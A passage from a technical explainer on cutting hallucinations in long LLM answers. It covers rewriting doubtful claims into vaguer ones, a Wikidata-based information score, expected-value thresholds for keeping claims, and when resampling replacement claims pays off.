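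Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims this way without the sampling, which raised the factual precision of biographies. The trained model kept the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. At a middle level, it shortened Miguel Díaz's birth date from 8 May 1994 to 1994. At a higher level, it gave almost no information, writing that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

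F1@K would give that sentence full credit if a checker accepted it, so vaguer claims need a measure of how much each one says. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose one in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* They count how many people in Wikidata, a public database, fit the claim:

information = 1 − ln(number who fit the claim) ÷ ln(number of people)

Of 12,352,844 people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. This gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28, so the broader statement keeps about 70% of the information.

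If a true claim is worth v instead of 1, it should stay only when p exceeds c ÷ (v + c). If c = 4 and "born in England" is worth 0.7, that claim needs a probability above 0.85, compared with 0.80 for "born in London". Suppose a model is 70% sure of London and 95% sure of England. Writing "London" has an expected value of −0.5, deleting the claim has a value of 0, and writing "England" has an expected value of about 0.47.

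Goren and colleagues built a system that splits a finished answer into claims and has the model give a confidence score for each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. They compared this with simply deleting doubtful claims on five models, averaging the error rate over every level of retained information. Using vaguer claims lowered the average error by 10% to 36% on FActScore's biographies and by 10% to 20% on LongFact. Prompting the model to revise each doubtful claim came much closer to their system than deletion did, with an average error only 8% to 10% higher than theirs. Most of the benefit may therefore come from allowing vaguer wording rather than from the ordered series of versions.

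Human and machine judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the preference was stronger for some models than others. The method can't help when the model is confident and wrong. The information measure reflects how rare a fact is, not how useful. Being born on 29 February would score about 0.45, more than being born in London, though few readers would find the date more informative.

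These systems work on finished text, but a rejection loop could try vaguer wording before leaving a segment out. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, adjusting how specific each claim is instead of accepting or rejecting the whole response.

### Filling the gap with another true claim

Deleting a claim or making it vaguer can only reduce the information in an answer, but resampling can add information by replacing a false claim with a true one. Whether that happens depends on how many more true claims about the subject the model can generate.

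If the detector removes exactly the two false claims from the long biography, the system can stop with ten true claims or draft two replacements. If Marwick were like the familiar subject in the earlier cases, 86% of accepted replacements would be true. If the biography had already used up the model's information about her, the figure might be closer to the 31% for the obscure subject.

| After removing two false claims | True claims | False claims | Value at c = 4 |
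|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Replace them, much still known | 11.7 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| Replace them, little still known | 10.6 | 1.4 | 5.1 |

Both kinds of replacement increase the number of true claims, so continuing to draft would look better in either case if only true claims counted. When false claims are penalised, replacing them is slightly better than stopping if the model has more knowledge to draw on, and much worse if it doesn't.

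A stricter threshold also makes sense when space is limited and there are many known facts to include. At c = 4, a claim with an 85% chance of being true is worth 0.25, so it should stay if the alternative is a gap. But if the next accepted claim is likely to have a 95% chance, worth 0.75, rejecting the weaker claim is better, as long as the extra draft takes little compute.

An open request such as "Tell me about Marwick" lets the model choose which facts to include. Li and colleagues report that SHARS preserved or increased the information in the model's answers, and on biographies its fuller setting averaged two more supported claims per answer than greedy decoding. The model has no such choice when the user asks for one particular fact, such as where Marwick taught.
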